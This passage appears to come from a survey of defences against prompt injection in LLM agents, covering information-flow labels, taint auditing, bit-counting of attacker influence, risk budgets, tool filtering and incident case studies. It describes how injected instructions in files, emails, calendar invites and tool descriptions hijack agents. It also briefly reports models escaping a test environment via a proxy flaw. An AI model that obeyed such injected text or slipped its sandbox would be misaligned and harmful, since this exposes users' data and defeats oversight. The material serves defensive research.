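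Fixed plans without policy checks use fewer resources, but they don't stop every attack. Garby and colleagues sorted the banking suite's 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan should stop it. In the other 47, the legitimate plan already contains the calls the attacker needs.

Two results were surprising even in the first group. In one, the task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's model wrote a program that went through the file and ran whichever tool each instruction called for. An attacker who could edit the file could therefore choose the actions, even though the plan was fixed.

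### Passing on fewer labels

Another remedy for label explosion is to find which messages influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a subset of the prompt that would produce a similar answer. The model then writes the answer again from that subset alone, and the new answer takes only the subset's labels. For example, if the assistant has read a stranger's email and a trusted memo, and the user asks about the memo, the model can write the second answer from the memo alone, so the answer stays trusted.

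Writing the answer again matters because the stranger's email is no longer in the prompt and can't affect the wording, although it may have affected which messages the method selected. The method requires extra model calls, and it wouldn't help with a request to summarise the stranger's email, since the summary depends on that email.

Labels can also be narrower at the sink. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that checks each part of a tool call separately. The system can take the path of a broken file from an error log that outsiders can influence, once trusted code has validated the path. It does not let the log determine which tool is used, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, the system completed 231 tasks safely and let no unauthorised action through.

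This suggests splitting the office assistant's tainted calls into two groups. An email is less worrying if only its text came from a stranger than if a stranger also influenced the choice of recipient or the decision to send it. When only the text is tainted, the worst outcome is a misleading message to the right person.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested their planners with GPT-4o against attacks written by someone who knew which tools the agent had. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack and the number of successful injections across all four suites.

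| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Variables only, with policy | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

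Labels and a policy are enough to stop the attacks, but they reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. Variables recover part of that loss. In the workspace suite, which most closely matches the office assistant, FIDES with its policy completed 59% of tasks, compared with 37% for the basic planner with the same policy and 75% for an agent without protection. A better model narrows the gap, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 and the policy off, FIDES was only 6.3 percentage points behind the basic planner.

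AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policy and 20 against the basic planner with labels. Costa and colleagues arrived at the zeros by examining these attacks by hand and excluding them. In some cases, the policy had blocked the call but the benchmark counted it anyway. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text. The exclusions are reasonable, but a zero means only that no attack violated the policy, and an attacker may still have had some effect.

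The labels were also close to perfect by design, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. An ordinary owner has no list of attacks to label from, so the experiment tests the planners and not the labelling.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak to show what a policy adds. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack in the Slack suite, even with no policy. The team therefore simulated a model that always follows injected instructions. Their system, ELBA, has a sub-agent read each piece of untrusted text. When that text contained an injection, they gave the sub-agent the attacker's text as its only instruction. They ran the 105 combinations seven times, for 735 attempts per model.

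| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policy | Attacks that succeeded, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 0% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37.4% | 0% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.5% | 0% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 0% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

This tests information-flow control better than a fixed set of attacks does, because the result doesn't depend on how skilled the attack writers were. The policy held even when the model no longer resisted attacks, but the task completion rate fell by 23 to 33 percentage points.

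### What the guarantees cover

For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*. An agent with this property doesn't copy secret data directly to where the attacker can see it, but it may still leak a little through its choices. If the agent visits one website when a bank balance is high and another when it is low, someone watching the websites learns something about the balance. Preventing such leaks completely would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

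CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two holes in its tracking of secrets. In a simplified version of their first example, a program assumes that a customer is rich and changes this to "not rich" if the balance is low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. For a rich customer nothing changes, so the variable still counts as public, and the program may email it to anyone. The second hole is a retry loop outside the part of the system that CaMeL tracks. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. These holes show how easily a careful design can miss a flow, though an attacker who can't influence the program would find them hard to use.

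Garby and colleagues offer a small programming language, LLMBDA, with a computer-checked proof that covers every program written in it, including code that a model generates during the task. The proof has an exception for endorsement, the deliberate marking of untrusted data as trusted. In 1,296 attacked runs on the banking suite, the attack succeeded against the team's agent twice. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack, but it also blocks the user's legitimate request.

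### Paraphrases, decisions and memory

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) examines whether untrusted text influenced a particular action, which is a narrower question than whether the text was in the prompt. The paper distinguishes three ways this influence can happen.

- *The content reaches the action in different words.* A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but to rewrite it in polished language. The report reveals the patient's diagnosis without repeating a sentence of the note.
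- *The text changes a decision and leaves no trace in the result.* A search result claims that company rules require sending all findings to a certain address first. The agent does so, and what it sends contains nothing from the search result.
- *The content goes through memory.* An agent stores a financial forecast on Monday and puts it in a report on Thursday, in a new session whose log doesn't mention the original document.

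NeuroTaint reads an agent's logs after the agent has finished. It builds a graph of where each piece of content came from and stores these origin labels with anything the agent saves, so that they survive into later sessions. For each sensitive action, it looks for phrases copied from untrusted text and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral.

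To test it, the team built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is supposed to influence the sensitive action in half of them. In the other half, the agent reads the content and takes the action, but the two are unrelated.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences found (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms (of 200) | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
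| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |

The false alarms are roughly what one would expect from conservative labels, because a rule that treats everything after an untrusted read as tainted will flag many actions that the text did not affect. The tainted share therefore probably overstates how often strangers influence the assistant.

The 92 misses are weaker evidence against FIDES, because Cai and colleagues' baseline mainly looks for known paths from a source to a sink. Under Costa and colleagues' labelling rule, the agent that obeyed the false company rules would have had an untrusted context, and the policy would have blocked the upload regardless of why the model chose it. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than with the idea. Leaving those four out raises its recall to 67.5%.

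The memory cases are a gap, because a label that exists only during one session can't protect the next. If the office assistant copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a folder that its owner trusts, the paragraph needs to keep its untrusted label. Otherwise the assistant will read it as trusted text the following week.

NeuroTaint has no guarantee and works too late to stop anything. Its figures also come from a benchmark its own developers wrote. On two older benchmarks, which test for unsafe actions in general, it did about as well as the FIDES baseline. Its recall on TaintBench fell to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, probably in large part because that model ignored many of the planted instructions, which left nothing to find in those cases. An owner could still use such an audit alongside the tainted share. The share would give a cautious figure for exposure, and the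 audit would estimate how often untrusted text actually made a difference.

### Who sets the labels

All of this depends on someone labeling the data correctly. GitHub's MCP server can now label its own data, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Microsoft explains that a policy can then stop an agent that has read both kinds from posting in public, which would have blocked the theft from private repositories that Invariant Labs demonstrated. For other servers, Microsoft suggests deriving labels from existing tool descriptions. Data from a tool that reaches the open internet would be labeled untrusted, and data from a tool that requires a login would be labeled private. These defaults are sensible but will sometimes be wrong, since a private repository can contain text copied from outside.

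Labelling whole tools is even simpler, but less precise. In Ntousakis (2026), *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a developer or administrator labels the data each tool reads and writes as high or low confidentiality. A gateway between the agent and its tools then enforces the labels. A single label doesn't fit a GitHub tool that can read both public and private repositories, so Ntousakis suggests splitting it into two tools or having it return a label with each result. A tool that reads a shared drive has the same problem if suppliers can edit one of the folders.

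If the owner labels a harmless file as untrusted, the assistant asks for approval too often, and somebody will notice. But when a hostile file is labelled as trusted, the policy lets the attack through and the log contains nothing unusual. This mistake also lowers the tainted share. Relabelling all four channels as trusted would reduce it from 70% to zero without making the assistant safer, so the tainted shares of two versions of an agent are comparable only if both versions use the same labelling rules.

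Tracking can also miss attacks in tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly leave attacks through them out of scope. Yet nearly a third of the attacks that Sakib and colleagues placed in tool descriptions succeeded. A planner that reads a hostile description still starts the session with a trusted label, so every call it makes under the attacker's influence is treated as trusted.

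## Measuring how much untrusted data can influence an action

A taint label records whether untrusted data influenced an action, but not how much. A stranger's email might affect only which of two folders the office assistant saves an attachment in, or it might determine the whole text of a message to the user's manager. A system with only two integrity labels marks both actions as untrusted. *Quantitative information flow* replaces the label with an amount of influence, usually in bits.

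### Mutual information and channel capacity

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. If $U$ is the untrusted text and $A$ is the agent's action, then

$$I(U;A) = \sum_{u,a} p(u,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(u,a)}{p(u)\,p(a)}$$

where $p(u,a)$ is the chance that text $u$ and action $a$ occur together. If the text has no effect on the action, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the total is 0.

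This average depends on what people usually send. Suppose the assistant marks each email as urgent or not, never makes a mistake, and gets one urgent email in ten. The mutual information is only 0.47 bits, because the mark is usually easy to guess. An attacker doesn't have to send the usual mix, so the worst case is more relevant. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce:

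$$C = \max_{p(u)} I(U;A) \ \le\ \log_2 k$$

where $k$ is the number of possible actions. For the urgency mark, the capacity is 1 bit. (In information theory, a channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs. Here it is the whole path from the untrusted text to the action, not just the inbox.)

### Contamination and forced values

Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Quantification of Integrity*, apply mutual information to programs that have both trusted and untrusted inputs. They define *contamination* as the amount of information about the untrusted input that someone learns from the trusted output, given the trusted input:

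$$I(U_{\text{in}};\, T_{\text{out}} \mid T_{\text{in}})$$

One example is a program that takes one bit from the attacker and one from the user, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both bits are random, the output alone reveals nothing about the attacker's bit. But someone who also knows the user's bit can work out the attacker's, so the contamination is 1 bit. It makes sense to take the user's request into account when measuring influence on an agent, too. An email to Alice doesn't suggest outside influence if the user asked for one, but it may if the user asked for an email to Bob.

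An attacker can also damage an output by removing information from it. Clarkson and Schneider call this *suppression* and measure it separately, as the information about the correct output that is missing from the actual one. If a hostile email causes a model to return an empty summary, most of the damage is suppression.

In 2009, James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song had proposed a measure that is easier to picture. They count the values that an attacker can force on a variable in a program and take the logarithm:

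$$\text{influence} = \log_2 |V|$$

where $V$ is the set of those values. An attacker who can choose any 32-bit memory address has 32 bits of influence, while one who can choose among eight fixed branches has 3. Clarkson and Schneider point out that this equals the contamination in a single run if the program is deterministic and the attacker controls every input that isn't fixed.

Newsome, McCamant and Song tested the measure on alarms from a taint tracker that watched network servers, including servers that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms attacked. Such a tracker raises an alarm when outside data affects where a program jumps next, even if the data only selects a legitimate branch. The measure separated the real attacks from the false alarms.

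### Restricting what an isolated model can return

The same count works for an isolated model that reads an email and passes an answer to the office assistant's main model. The upper limit on the sender's influence depends only on the answers that the software allows:

| Permitted answer | Number of possible answers | Most bits per call |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight folder names | 8 | 3 |
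| 200 characters from a 95-character alphabet | $95^{200}$ | about 1,314 |

The last figure is 200 × log₂ 95, or 200 × 6.57. By the same calculation, a 5,000-character email could carry about 32,800 bits if the main model read it directly.

The isolated model can't pass on an instruction because it can only choose from eight folder names, all written by the owner. This greatly reduces the sender's influence, but the sender may still affect which folder the model picks, and an invoice in the wrong folder may go unpaid.

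FIDES can include these limits in its labels. Costa and colleagues rank return types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy may then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action, because the attacker's influence is at most 1 bit. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) also restricts replies by data type. This is meant to handle tasks that the original dual LLM pattern can't, because in that pattern the main model never sees what a reply contains.

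Repeated calls can undo the restriction. If an isolated model answers $n$ questions with $k$ options each, there are $k^n$ possible sets of answers, so they can carry at most $n \log_2 k$ bits. A hundred yes-or-no answers could carry 100 bits, enough to spell out any string of 15 characters. A planner that asked about an email one letter at a time would rebuild the free text that the restriction was supposed to keep out.

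The sum is only an upper bound. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program reveals the last bit of an untrusted number on its first run and the last two bits on its second. The total is 2 bits, not 3, because both runs reveal the last bit. It also makes sense to add up the bits separately for each action. If the assistant files 40 attachments a day, the folder choices could carry 120 bits, but no single filing decision depends on more than 3 of them. If 40 such answers all feed into one outgoing email, up to 120 bits could influence that email.

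Garby and colleagues object that exemptions for small answers are hard to audit, because nobody can tell on a given run whether a yes-or-no value that got past the policy was harmless or part of a leak. They also point out that Costa and colleagues left the exemption switched off in their own evaluation, so FIDES's good results on AgentDojo don't show how safe the exemption is.

Some tasks need more than a choice from a list. For example, an agent that fixes a reported bug has to know what the bug is. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but limits its length. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material but can't take any privileged action, while a "Safe Agent" does the work without ever seeing the material. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. The software cuts off or blocks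 hints that are too long. Since both agents already have most of the context, the hint only has to contain what is missing. An owner can raise the limit so that more tasks get completed, but this increases the risk.

This design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest models tend to be long, but that may stop being true. Hu and colleagues also run every hint through a prompt injection detector. The limit applies to each hint separately, so at 100 characters per hint, a task with 40 steps could pass on about 26,000 bits. Lee and colleagues got several models to reassemble instructions from two fragments, so it would be worth testing whether an attacker can spread an instruction over many hints.

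### When one bit is enough

A few bits can do a lot of harm. For example, an agent might ask an isolated model whether an invoice is genuine and pay it if the answer is yes. An attacker with a forged invoice only needs to control that one-bit answer. A 200-character summary that the user reads and deletes could carry over a thousand times as much information and do no harm.

The number of bits also doesn't measure an attack's chance of success. Suppose a forger can write an invoice that should get a yes, but the isolated model gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten. Those errors reduce the capacity from 1 bit to 0.53, but the forger still gets paid nine times out of ten.

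Ordinary software has the same problem. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) describes two bugs in one short program. Both let an attacker write past the end of a 256-byte area of memory and choose among 40 sizes for the write (5.3 bits). With the first bug, all 40 sizes are close to $2^{64}$ bytes, so the program always crashes. With the second, they run from 257 to 296 bytes, which lets the attacker overwrite up to 40 bytes and perhaps take control of the program. The second bug is clearly more urgent, even though the count is the same for both.

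Lacombe and Bardin's remedy is to give each possible value $v$ a threat level $w(v)$ and add these up over the set $D$ of values the attacker can obtain:

$$\sum_{v \in D} w(v)$$

For an agent, $D$ could be the set of actions that the untrusted text might trigger, and $w(v)$ the harm each would do. The sum rewards designs that remove dangerous options, but it also grows with the number of minor ones. An attacker needs only the worst option, so an owner should look at the largest $w(v)$ too:

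| Decision by the office assistant | Most bits | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight folders to save an attachment in | 3 | A document is hard to find |
| Whether to send a private file to the person who asked for it | 1 | A stranger gets the file |
| What to write in a 200-character summary for the manager | 1,314 | The manager acts on false information |

The one-bit decision probably needs the user's approval more than the other two. Counting bits is more useful for comparing two designs for the same decision, such as a free-text reply and a folder name, because the possible harm is then similar.

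### Estimating influence through a language model

The limits so far come from counting possible answers. It is much harder to find out how much of that capacity an attacker can actually use. Newsome, McCamant and Song could translate a program's instructions into logical formulas and have a solver count the solutions. But a language model's answer depends on billions of numerical parameters, and there are $95^{5000}$ possible emails of 5,000 characters to try.

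Testing can narrow the range of possible capacities. If testers find emails that reliably produce five of the eight folder names, the capacity is at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits. For free text, the gap between the capacity testers can demonstrate and the theoretical limit would be very large.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes *soft labels* as one remedy for label explosion. Each output would carry labels that record roughly how much information it contains about each labelled input. For example, the office assistant might read an email and a web page, then write a reply that contains a lot of information about the email and almost none about the page. Soft labels would record that difference, which a hard label listing both sources would miss. The paper also suggests removing or changing an input to see how the agent's actions change, which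 is close to NeuroTaint's counterfactual question.

The paper presents soft labels as a research problem, but one method already produces suitable numbers. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a slight change to the embeddings of one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. A large shift means the output depends heavily on that passage. Since the exact mutual information is intractable, they replace the model with a simpler mathematical channel that behaves the same way for small changes. They give a computer-checked proof that the result is an upper bound on the local flow under certain smoothness conditions.

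In one example, an agent screens job applications for an employer that requires five years of professional Python and machine-learning experience. An applicant with two years of JavaScript experience adds an instruction to their CV telling the agent to recommend hiring them at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could block the recommendation because the applicant's text influenced it more than the employer's criteria did.

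These 82 bits are a different measure from the bits in the return-type table. They depend on the size of the change the method assumes, and they describe small changes to one particular prompt, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the entire CV. The comparison with the 27 bits for the employer's criteria is therefore more informative than the 82 bits alone.

Štorek and colleagues found nearly all the harmful flows across three benchmarks. When GIF flagged the influential passages for a small judge model, the judge did at least as well as GPT-5.5 without GIF, at about an eightieth of the cost. Computing the score requires access to a model's internals, but scores from small open models carried over to models up to 200 times larger.

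Soft labels would still need a threshold, and underestimating a hostile email's influence would be as dangerous as labelling it trusted. An attacker who knew the threshold could also try to stay below it, perhaps by spreading the attack over several actions.

### Limiting how much an agent does

The risk quantities in *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) are much easier to measure, because they describe the agent's tool calls rather than the model's reasoning. The idea of giving each task a risk budget goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. A risk budget suits agents because a series of permitted actions can add up to an attack. For example, an injected log entry might get an agent to restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is allowed.

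Before a task begins, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer or three emails in total. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. The category determines which tools are allowed and sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens used. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of ordinary past runs.

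An ordinary program with no language model then checks every call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the activity thresholds, the program only holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 calls would rise to 67.5 after three holds, so these thresholds can slow a persistent attack but may not stop it.

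If an agent can email only one permitted recipient, an attacker has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of control over who gets the email. A $200 spending limit leaves 20,000 possible amounts in whole cents, or 14.3 bits, compared with 26.6 bits for a $1 million limit. Lowering the limit from $1 million to $200 cuts the bits by less than half, but it cuts the largest possible loss by a factor of 5,000.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap, which covers 14 domains and has an AI agent write the attacks, and GPT-4.1 on the others. The table gives results without RATION and with it:

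| Benchmark | ASR | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are very good results for a defence that reduces utility so little. On DTap, Twin Agent had an ASR of 20.5% and completed only 54.9% of tasks under attack. With a tool filter, the ASR fell to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of tasks. However, the past runs came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and an office assistant's requests may vary more than the benchmark's tasks.

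Most of the protection comes from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced the ASR from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. The list of allowed tools brought it to 5.9% and the activity thresholds to 1.4%, although the thresholds also lowered utility under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In DTap's telecom domain, the thresholds did not change the ASR, which was already down to 6.4%. This is plausible because an attack that needs a single payment or email hardly changes the number of calls, so only a rule about the recipient or the amount would catch it.

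Du and colleagues also tested RATION in the telecom domain against attackers who could adapt to it. The attack success rate rose to 12.0% with one automated method and 15.7% with another. Most of the successful attacks used tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the team added a check that restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2% with both methods.

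## Whether more channels mean more compromises

A count of untrusted channels measures risk only if attackers succeed more often against agents that have more of them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from similar counts for ordinary software and from experiments that vary the number of tools an agent has, most of which change several things at once.

### Evidence from ordinary software

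The first attack surface counts matched what people already believed. Windows Server 2003 had the lowest score of the seven Windows versions measured, and the scores were consistent with the versions' record against worms such as Code Red and Nimda. Manadhata and Wing counted 14 kinds of feature on three versions of Red Hat Linux and one of Debian, and their result matched Debian's reputation as the more secure system. This is weak support, because a system's reputation may depend on the same visible features that the count includes. Howard and colleagues called their work "only a first step".

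Manadhata and Wing later looked for better evidence. They surveyed Linux administrators, compared the metric's attributes with the severity ratings in Microsoft's security bulletins, and checked whether security patches for Firefox and ProFTPD reduced the measured attack surface. Most of the patches did. These studies largely support the choice of what to measure, but they don't show that attackers break into a program more often when its score is twice as high.

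Known bugs are much easier to count than break-ins, but they aren't quite a fair test either, because the metric doesn't measure code quality. In *Network Attack Surface*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated the attack surfaces of 34 programs, converted each into a probability and multiplied it by the number of days since the program's release. They then compared the results with the number of vulnerabilities in a public database.

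Zhang and colleagues found a positive correlation for 25 of the 34 programs and no clear relationship for the other nine. One of the nine, the backup system Amanda, had a fairly large score but only one known vulnerability. They suggest that popularity explains such cases, since attackers spend more time on widely used software. To reduce the effect of popularity, they also compared 53 versions of OpenSSL, an encryption library, and found that vulnerabilities and scores followed similar trends in all three branches.

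These results are hard to interpret because the score multiplies attack surface by days of availability. A program that has been available for ten years gets a higher score, and people have also had more time to find bugs in it. Scores and bug counts would therefore tend to rise together even if attack surface had no effect. Comparing bug counts with days alone would show how much attack surface adds.

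Zhang and colleagues also cite a Microsoft trial on Windows 8 that used crash records to estimate which parts of the system attackers can reach. Those parts were 48.6% of the software but contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. Relative to its size, the exposed code had about 18 times as many known vulnerabilities as the rest. The trial is good evidence that exposure matters, though it shows where vulnerabilities are within one system rather than how compromises increase with the size of the attack surface.

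Researchers also mean different things by "attack surface". *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The rest contained 48 definitions, and those cited by other works fell into six groups. Some definitions cover every route by which data can enter a program, while others cover only the vulnerabilities that users can reach, so by those definitions a program without bugs has no attack surface. Two studies could therefore both report that attack surface predicts vulnerabilities but have measured different things. The same could happen with two studies of agents if one counted servers and the other counted data sources.

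### Removing the tools a task doesn't need

In AgentDojo's tool filter, a model selects the tools that seem relevant to the user's task before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored the published runs with GPT-4o on 76 tasks. The filter cut attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% with every tool.

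Later results vary widely. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports a similar attack success rate for GPT-4o with the filter, averaging 5.6% across three kinds of attack. With Qwen3-Max, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks. In the banking tests by Sakib and colleagues, the filter also stopped every attack but cut utility by more than half. *VeriGrey* (2026), which describes an automated search for attacks, added a filter to Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The filter prevented many attacks, and the agent still produced a patch every time, though not necessarily a working one. Five of the attacker's tasks still succeeded with attack prompts from the automated search.

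Part of this variation probably comes from the filtering model, which has to predict what a task will need before anyone has read the relevant email or file. When its prediction is too narrow, the agent can do almost nothing, which makes it look very secure.

A filter of this kind removes both tools that read and tools that act, so its success doesn't show which removal helped. Shavit's own defence gives some indication. In it, a model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools, and an ordinary program then blocks calls that don't fit the plan. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, one that fetches web pages, and 24 that change something or send something out. The strictest version of the defence left attack success at 2.0%, measured at the step that does the damage.

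Exempting all 44 reading tools from the checks left attack success at 2.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call fell from 31.1% to 23.2%. Exempting the web fetcher as well raised attack success to 5.8%. Shavit attributes the rise to the fetcher's ability to send data out in a web address, so the fetcher mattered here as a sink.

Shavit replayed logs of old runs and counted only suspicious calls that came after the attacker's text had appeared. A defence that kept the agent from reading that text would not have improved the score. The test therefore shows the value of guarding harmful actions once an attack has arrived, but it can't measure the value of closing the channel the attack came through, so it doesn't show that reading tools are harmless.

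### Fewer actions, or less untrusted text

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, reports experiments on both sides of this question. Alhindi used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with computer-checked security proofs, to control which functions an agent can call. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack suites, GPT-4o mini received descriptions of all the functions in every run. It could call any of them in one condition, while in the other the kernel blocked calls to every function that the benchmark's reference solution for the task didn't use.

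Attack success fell from 48% to 7% when the kernel restricted which functions the agent could call, over 747 attempts in each condition. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks, compared with 68% when it could call every function, a difference that could be due to chance. The attacks still misled the model, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls that it tried to make under attack. Every attack that succeeded despite the restriction used only functions the user's task needed. About half of these used the payment function, because permission to send money doesn't restrict who receives it.

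Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that did whatever the attacker wanted. With every function available, it succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With the restricted set it succeeded in 67. Since the script needed no persuading, the model's resistance to injected text cannot explain the drop. It comes from limiting what the agent can do. (The reference solutions make this a best case. An owner who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would have to grant more.)

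A smaller experiment tested an agent that could take harmful actions but did not read untrusted text directly. Alhindi built a team of agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads supplier email and passes information to others, including a coordinator that can change the suppliers' bank details. The test email contained a genuine invoice and instructions for any AI assistant to change the supplier's account. The instructions reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven.

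Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. A difference of seven to zero is unlikely to be due to chance, though this was one email and one model. The plain count might not reflect the improvement, because the firm still receives supplier email and the sender still controls the four extracted fields.

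### Adding tools and servers

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) comes closest to a graph of compromises against the number of channels. Maloyan and Namiot connected agents to between one and five MCP servers, and the attacker always controlled one of them. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024.

| Servers connected | Hostile servers | ASR | Attack spread to another server |
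|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47.8% | not applicable |
| 2 | 1 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

Attack success rises with each added server, even though only one server is ever hostile. The extra servers give the attacker more to reach, such as files, databases and a chat application. The table is therefore better evidence for counting what an agent can do than for counting its untrusted input channels.

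Maloyan and Namiot also varied how freely data could move between servers. With no restrictions, attacks that crossed from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time, and the agent completed 94.2% of tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer, the figures were 31.7% and 87.4%. With no transfers allowed, they were 8.7% and 61.8%. Changing the data-flow rule thus affected attack success more than going from one server to five did, but a list of connected servers would not show which rule was in place.

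More tools can even make an agent appear safer if it is tested only with an attack that was tuned on fewer tools. *SEAL* (2026) used the small model Qwen-2.5-7B to test an attack that plants text in a tool, and first tuned the attack on an agent with three tools. The attack still worked moderately well with four or five tools, but did much worse with more and failed completely with 20. Retuning it on larger sets of tools raised its success rate with 20 tools to 66.7%.

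### Incidents by channel

Four cases documented outside benchmarks in 2025 each involved a different channel. In June, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal data by sending an email. In August, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that a Google Calendar invitation could take control of the Gemini assistant. The same month, the browser company Brave reported that a Reddit comment could hijack Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. The fourth case is the theft from private GitHub repositories that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

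| Channel | Agent | What the attacker's text achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data left in the web address of an image |
| Calendar | Gemini | The assistant operated devices in the user's home |
| Repository | Claude Desktop with GitHub's server | Private details appeared in a public pull request |
| Web page | Comet | A one-time login code appeared in a public reply |

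Each of these four agents had at least one untrusted channel, so a channel count with a threshold of one would have flagged them all, but it would also have flagged nearly every other useful agent. A higher threshold would have missed the GitHub agent, which had only one untrusted channel, compared with the office assistant's four, but was still compromised. Checking for an untrusted source together with a harmful action would also have flagged all four agents, and would have identified the features that made them dangerous.

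Some failures involve no hostile input. Alhindi mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the package proxy, which was their only route out. Counting untrusted input channels does not measure the risk that an agent will bypass a barrier on its own.

All four cases in the table are demonstrations by researchers, who tend to pick well-known products and publish the attacks that work. Criminals have less reason to publish theirs. The phishing emails that Barracuda found in October 2026 show that some attackers are trying such attacks, but not how often they succeed.

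Reviews have a similar bias. *Agents of Chaos* covers 284 attacks from 98 sources, and attacks on tools and MCP make up the largest group. One of its searches included the terms MCP and tool poisoning, while none named email or calendars. The review also combines attacks delivered by web page, email or document into one record if they exploit the same weakness. This makes sense for a catalogue of mechanisms, but an owner can't use the totals to judge whether the inbox is more dangerous than the web.

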